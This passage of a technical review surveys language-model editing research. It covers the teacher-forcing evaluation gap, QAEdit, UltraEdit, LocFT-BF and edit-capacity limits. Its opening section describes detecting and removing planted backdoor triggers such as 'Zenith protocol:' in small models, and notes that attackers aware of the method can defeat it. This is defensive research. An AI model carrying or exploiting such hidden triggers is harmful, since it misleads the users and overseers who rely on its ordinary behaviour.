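The third step matters because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. Suppose one token has a raw value of 5.0, but clean models average 4.8 for it, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is only 0.5. A second token with a raw value of 1.2, a clean average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 6. In one comparison, Khilar found the trigger in all three models using standardised scores and in none using raw values.

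Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned a token from the real trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, eight on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2 medium. For "Quartz ledger:" it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. However, the 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, and even 14 independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 81%. Khilar did not test the final procedure on models above 500 million parameters, and found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

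Finding a token's trace does not show where the model stores the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. As in the Gaperon models, detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour were separate problems.

### Removing a trigger by editing out a token

Khilar also tried to remove the behaviour with a rank-one edit that projects the recovered token's direction out of the first six layers. For a direction d of length 1, projecting it out of a matrix W gives

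W′x = Wx − (d · x)Wd

The change is proportional to d · x, so, like a ROME edit, it affects every token with a component along d, not just the one the edit targets.

Across 17 models with five trigger designs, the edit lowered the trigger's average success rate from 100% to 14%. Average accuracy on untriggered prompts fell from 87% to 82%, and perplexity rose by about 1%. In 14 models the edit met all of Khilar's criteria, which required the trigger to work less than 10% of the time and allowed only small losses elsewhere.

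Failures in a few models account for most of these average changes. For the five models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the reported means and standard deviations imply that the edit completely removed the trigger from four and left it fully working in the fifth. The fifth also lost nearly all of its accuracy on untriggered prompts. It was presumably the model for which the search had returned "capital", a word that appears in the questions.

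The effect of projecting out part of the real trigger depended on which word piece was chosen. The tokenizer splits "Zenith protocol:" into "Zen", "ith", "protocol" and a colon. Projecting out only "Zen" left the trigger working but reduced accuracy on untriggered prompts. Khilar attributes this drop to overlap between the direction of "Zen" and those of ordinary tokens, which lost part of their signal too. The trigger probably kept working because the remaining pieces were enough to identify it. Projecting out "protocol", which the search ranked first, stopped the trigger from working. The model processes text from left to right, so it cannot distinguish "Zenith protocol:" from the decoy "Zenith phase:" until the second word, which may be why "protocol" mattered more.

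The edit was only relatively specific, since projecting out a random token also lowered the trigger's success rate, to 65% on average. The edit still worked much better than another round of training on clean data, after which the trigger succeeded 99% of the time. Subtracting a general direction for agreeing with the user reduced the success rate to 3%, but also lowered accuracy on untriggered prompts by 20 points.

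A simple text filter did at least as well as the edit. On six other triggers, deleting the recovered token from each prompt before it reached the model lowered average success to 5%, compared with 10% for the edit. Accuracy on untriggered prompts was 88% with the filter and 86% with the edit. Khilar therefore does not present the edit as the better defence. The edit's one advantage is that it is stored in the weights, whereas everyone who runs the model has to apply the filter.

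## Triggered edits in free writing, in large numbers and after further training

Most of the success rates reported so far come from short prompts given to a model soon after the edit. A model in use writes whole answers, accumulates more edits and may go through further training. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models answer ordinary questions freely. Six editing methods averaged a 38.5% success rate on the chat version of Llama 2, whereas earlier papers had reported rates of about 96%.

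### Teacher forcing

Many editing papers score answers by teacher forcing. The tester gives the model the question together with the correct answer, and the model predicts every token of that answer in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. Each prediction is therefore based on the correct earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. The score is usually the share of predicted tokens that match the correct answer.

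Suppose an answer has three tokens. Given the correct earlier tokens, the model predicts the first correctly on 60% of questions, and the second and third on 95% each. The teacher-forced score is the average, 83%. When the model writes freely, one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, so only 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 54%, of its answers are correct if the errors are independent.

### QAEdit and the gap

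To measure success in free writing, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the edited model has to answer "Horacio Coppola". Each question comes with a rephrasing and an unrelated question. The researchers made edits only for questions the model had answered wrongly, and made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

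In the realistic test, unlike the usual one, a task instruction precedes the question, the model continues from its own earlier words, it writes until it produces a stop signal such as a full stop, and a second language model judges the whole answer. The table shows reliability averaged over six methods and three models.

| Questions | Usual test | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
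| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Success also fell by more than half on zsRE, an older benchmark, so the new questions explain little of the gap.

### Which part of the test causes it

Yang and colleagues then changed the test one part at a time, using Llama 3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each column of the table includes the changes from the columns to its left. FT-M fine-tunes a feed-forward layer of the kind ROME edits.

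| Method | Usual test | Task instruction added | Model's own earlier words | Whole answer judged | Natural stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

For four of the five methods, the last change lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did, although the paper's abstract singles out teacher forcing. The usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't score whatever the model writes next. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, drifted to another subject or contradicted themselves. One wrote that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", the target answer, and continued "ends at noon on April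 2nd".

Some of this extra text may have little to do with the edit, because a language model without chat training often keeps writing after it has answered. The task instruction helped, since without it natural stopping cut FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%.

GRACE failed for a different reason. Its key is the hidden state at the end of the bare question, and an instruction before the question changes that state, so almost every edit failed to activate. Only 0.3% of whole answers were right, so the 41.2% that remained probably consists mostly of tokens the unedited model would also predict when given the correct earlier ones. Stealth edits may have the same weakness.

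### How edits add up

A single graded edit usually has little effect on unrelated text, about 1/80 of a full shift for ROME on GPT-2 XL. If many edits of equal size push in independent directions, their combined effect grows with the square root of their number, so the effect of 1,000 edits on a typical input would be √1000/80, or about 0.4 of a full shift. If all 1,000 pushed in the same direction, the effect would be 12.5 full shifts.

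Thresholded edits accumulate differently. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent gates, each of which opens falsely on 0.01% of prompts. The share of prompts that open at least one gate is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

The other 90.5% get exactly the original model's output. With 10,000 such gates, the share of prompts affected rises to 63%. To keep it at 1% with 1,000 gates, each gate could activate falsely on only about 1 in 100,000 prompts. Real gates affect fewer prompts than these figures suggest, because gates with similar triggers activate on the same prompts, but some prompts may be affected several times. HoReN's gates must be far more selective than those in the example, since its locality fell by only 11 points over 50,000 edits.

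### Collapse after 1,000 edits

Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another to the same model. The results for Llama 3 were as follows.

| Method | Reliability, usual test | Reliability, free writing | Locality, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 92.5% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 52.6% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 36.8% | 2.2% | 100.0% |

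The stricter scoring did not cause the collapse of ROME and MEMIT, because both also failed in the usual test. A known inconsistency in the original ROME code did not cause it either, because the experiment used a corrected version. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but its edits almost never worked. WISE had low locality, although its own paper reports near-perfect figures. A single low-scoring edit may have lowered WISE's threshold enough for much of the unrelated text to trigger the edits.

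A smaller experiment with MEMIT measured the damage as edits accumulated. The researchers divided 100 questions into five groups of 20 and edited one group at a time. Success on the first group fell sharply as they added the others, and success on the later groups was lower from the start. MEMIT worked best when all the edits were made in one batch, because it can then balance them against one another. Even so, no method exceeded 30% on 1,000 edits in the experiments with larger batches.

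### UltraEdit and two million edits

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, report a method that supports up to two million edits. For each edit it records the hidden state h at the answer position and the gradient there, which indicates how the output should change. It rescales both using a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, and uses the results to compute a desired change v. It then solves for the weight change in one step. For a single edit, the formula adds to the output for any other hidden state x

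((h · x) / (1 + h · h)) v

The gate is therefore graded, like ROME's. The running statistics control the size of successive changes. In a test with 20,000 zsRE edits, removing the rescaling lowered average success from 84.5% to 36.2%, and keeping the rescaling but no longer updating the statistics lowered it to 1.1%.

Gu and colleagues argue that rescaling serves the same function as the covariance matrix in MEMIT. This is only approximately true, because rescaling each entry separately does not remove the correlations between entries.

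The method's high scores also depend on the test. For zsRE edits, the table compares the paper's main score with a language model's judgement of the whole answer.

| Model | Unedited, main score | UltraEdit, main score | UltraEdit, whole answer judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 44.5% | 85.3% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3 | 36.8% | 90.1% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.3% | 82.0% | 32.7% |

Unedited models already score well above zero on the main measure. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), a study of UltraEdit's rescaling, lists the same starting figure for Mistral, and scores of 0.00% for MEMIT and AlphaEdit on that model. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 74.3% on the main measure, well below UltraEdit, but ranked above it with 58.5% when the judge graded whole answers.

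One of the paper's examples looks like a product of teacher forcing. When asked which place borders Guipronvel, the edited model gave "Saintouguin" instead of "plouguin". The beginning is wrong but the ending is right, as happens when a model predicts the wrong first token and then receives the correct one before predicting the rest.

UltraEdit's score on unrelated questions is a poor measure of locality, because it counts correct answers instead of unchanged ones. On the paper's benchmark, Llama 3's score on these questions rose from 27.2% before editing to 68.7% after 20,000 edits, so at least 41% of the scored predictions changed. The edits may have taught the model the dataset's short answer format, which would be a useful side effect but outside their scope.

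Llama 3 kept almost the same scores on four general benchmarks after 20,000 edits, but Gu and colleagues did not repeat that test after two million edits.

### Fine-tuning on all the edits together

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that UltraEdit's general abilities fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits. After 3,000 zsRE edits, UltraEdit's reliability in free writing was only 35% to 40% on three models. Their method, LocFT-BF, reached 99% on all three by fine-tuning one chosen part of the network.

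LocFT-BF differs from earlier fine-tuning editors mainly in the order of training. It passes over the whole set of edits several times. Earlier editors trained on one edit until the model had learned it and then moved to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Changing only the order of training in FT-M raised its success on 1,000 zsRE edits from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama 3 and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral. Training on several edits at once then reduced the damage to general abilities.

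LocFT-BF also held 100,000 edits in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with 99.8% reliability and 57.6% generalisation. The model's average score on five general benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. However, the comparison with other editors is uneven because LocFT-BF requires keeping the old edits and training on them again whenever new ones arrive.

A model can also keep its general abilities while almost all of its answers to questions near the edits change. In Jeong and colleagues' CounterFact test, LocFT-BF left only 1.9% of predictions on unrelated prompts unchanged.

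### A claimed limit of 13 edits

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that no method of this kind can make many edits that are both local and general. Guo treats a weight matrix as a store of n features, each with its own key vector in d dimensions. The argument assumes more features than dimensions and nearly orthogonal keys, with the dot product of any two at most c/√d.

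An edit then cannot succeed with perfect locality. For example, the key (0.7, 0.7) is 0.7 times the sum of the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix's output for the first key is therefore 0.7 times the sum of the outputs for the other two, so an edit cannot change it without changing at least one of the others.

Guo goes on to estimate how many edits a model can take before the total disturbance passes a tolerance τ:

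K\* = τ√d / (cη(1 − d/n))

Here η is the average size of an edit. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Guo uses d = 4,096, n/d = 2.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, which gives a limit of about 13.

The number is much less certain than the incompatibility. The proof assumes that keys overlap by at most c/√d, but it works only if they overlap by at least about that much. Random keys would meet this requirement on average, but with c near 0.8. The formula also adds the disturbances as if they all pointed in the same direction. If their directions were random, the same values would allow about 160 edits.

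Guo measured a steady decline in retention, with no sudden drop at 13 edits. Llama 2 retained 99.1% of 5,000 other facts after one ROME edit, 90.8% after 10, 84.1% after 15 and 58.1% after 50. Guo chose the tolerance to match measurable losses on facts of this kind, so the formula was partly bound to agree with the results for this model. The smaller models provide better evidence, with predicted limits of 4.7, 6.2 and 9.1 edits and observed limits of about 5, 6 and 9. For MEMIT, which spreads each edit over three layers, the formula predicts a limit of 38 edits, but retention had already fallen to 83.7% after 25.

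Results with newer methods do not support 13 as a limit on usable edits. In Yang, Tang and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit still had 64.5% reliability after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, and the benchmark average had fallen by less than three points. Guo argues that methods from 2025 with much higher capacity escape the limit by relaxing one of its conditions, for example by keeping edits in an external memory. AlphaEdit and LocFT-BF write to ordinary weights instead, but they lose locality, as the theorem implies they must. The theorem does not cover thresholded edits, because it applies only to changes that act linearly on every key.

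### Facts that follow from an edit

If an edit moves a company's headquarters from Paris to Rome, the model should also change its answer about the country where the company is based. The RippleEdits benchmark, created in 2023, tests such consequences. WikiBigEdit, a newer benchmark built from real changes to the Wikidata database, includes 17,541 "multi-hop" questions, which require the model to combine facts. Gu and colleagues tested UltraEdit on WikiBigEdit with about 17,000 edits.

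| Model | Edited questions, before → after | Multi-hop questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 30.0% → 73.8% | 21.8% → 29.3% |
| Mistral | 39.1% → 76.0% | 29.9% → 35.8% |
| Llama 3 | 24.9% → 79.6% | 26.4% → 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.0% → 73.4% | 22.1% → 32.7% |

Scores rose by 37 to 55 points on the edited questions but by only 6 to 11 on multi-hop questions. AlphaEdit did worse than no editing, with multi-hop scores below 0.1% on GPT-J and Llama 3. This is consistent with Iofinova and Alistarh's artificial models, in which changing a person's employer almost never changed the town where they lived.

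A gate can cause this failure by staying closed on a question that does not resemble the trigger. Even if the gate opens, the edit may add the new fact too late in the network for the model to look up a second one. UltraEdit changes layers 29 and 30 of Mistral's 32, which leaves almost no later layers for that lookup. Mistral also had the smallest multi-hop gain, but one model is weak evidence for this explanation.

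### Whether edits survive later training

Further training can erase an edit even when the training data is unrelated to the edited fact. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) gives the example of an edit that makes a model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The researchers removed every training example related to the edited facts, yet some edits still disappeared. How many survived depended on both the editing method and the new task.

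*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) made zsRE edits in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 and then trained the models on commonsense questions. Training all the weights damaged many more edits than LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank addition to them. In models edited with MEND, which uses a separate network to compute each weight change, the proportion of lost edits grew with the number of edits. But fine-tuning raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-2 XL by 3.37 points. Presumably, the new answers to some failed edits had been only slightly less probable than the old ones, so a small change to the weights was enough to make them more probable.

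AlphaEdit's edits decayed more than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit stores its edits in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, and the paper suggests that fine-tuning can freely overwrite these directions. This explanation is uncertain because a gradient step changes a matrix mainly along the keys of the training text, which should have little component in those directions. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which could cause the decay by moving the trigger's key away from the stored one.

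Such a movement would especially damage narrow gates. A stealth edit switches off completely if training turns the trigger's hidden state by more than 5.7 degrees, whereas a graded edit would lose only part of its effect. Triggers learned in training can withstand further training much better. In Khilar's experiments, a planted trigger still worked 99% of the time after another round of training on clean data.

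Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, should affect edits differently. If the stored weights are multiples of 0.01, rounding will erase a change of 0.003 in about 70% of them and enlarge it to 0.01 in the other 30%. The average change is still 0.003, so an edit spread over many weights should mostly survive, with some added noise. That noise could reverse an edit that makes the new answer only slightly more likely than the old one, or keep a very narrow gate from opening.

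### Would edits based on the mechanism transfer better?

One argument for editing is that fine-tuning shapes behaviour only on inputs like the training data, whereas an edit based on a correct account of how the network produces a behaviour should have the predicted effect on a much wider range of inputs. Such an edit might also need fewer examples, and it could separate qualities that human ratings mix together. For example, people who rate economics papers may reward persuasive writing as well as true claims, but an edit to the right mechanism could in principle make a model's papers more truthful without also making them more persuasive.

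In one encouraging example, researchers found a unit that controlled the brightness of lamps in an image generator trained on bedrooms, and used it to turn the lamps off. They had failed to do this with other image generators by changing the prompt. However, light still reflected off the wall after the edit, and the researchers could not control two lamps in the same picture separately. They also did not compare the edit with fine-tuning.

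Comparisons on language models give the argument little support so far. ROME is based on an account of where models store facts, while FT-M trains a similar layer without using the details of that account. *The Mirage of Model Editing* tested single edits in free writing on three models. On all three, ROME's edits carried over better than FT-M's to rephrased zsRE questions, but FT-M's carried over better to rephrased QAEdit questions.

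Yang, Tang and colleagues also separately fine-tuned 160 parts of Llama 3, and nearly all of them could learn the edits. An engineer therefore doesn't need to know where a fact is stored to change it, though the choice of layer affected how well the edits carried over to rephrasings.

Their CounterFact test comes closer to testing the claim about transfer, because it puts irrelevant text before each edited prompt. On Llama 3, MEMIT succeeded on 48.5% of these prompts and AlphaEdit on 39.9%, compared with 33.2% for LocFT-BF. MEMIT and AlphaEdit probably did better because they prepare their edits with varied text in front of the prompt. When LocFT-BF was trained on similar examples, it outperformed both.

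These results do not refute the argument, which requires a correct account of the mechanism. ROME's account is incomplete because its key identifies only the subject. A fair test would compare fine-tuning with an edit to a mechanism that researchers had already confirmed by experiment, and would test both on inputs unlike any used to prepare either one.
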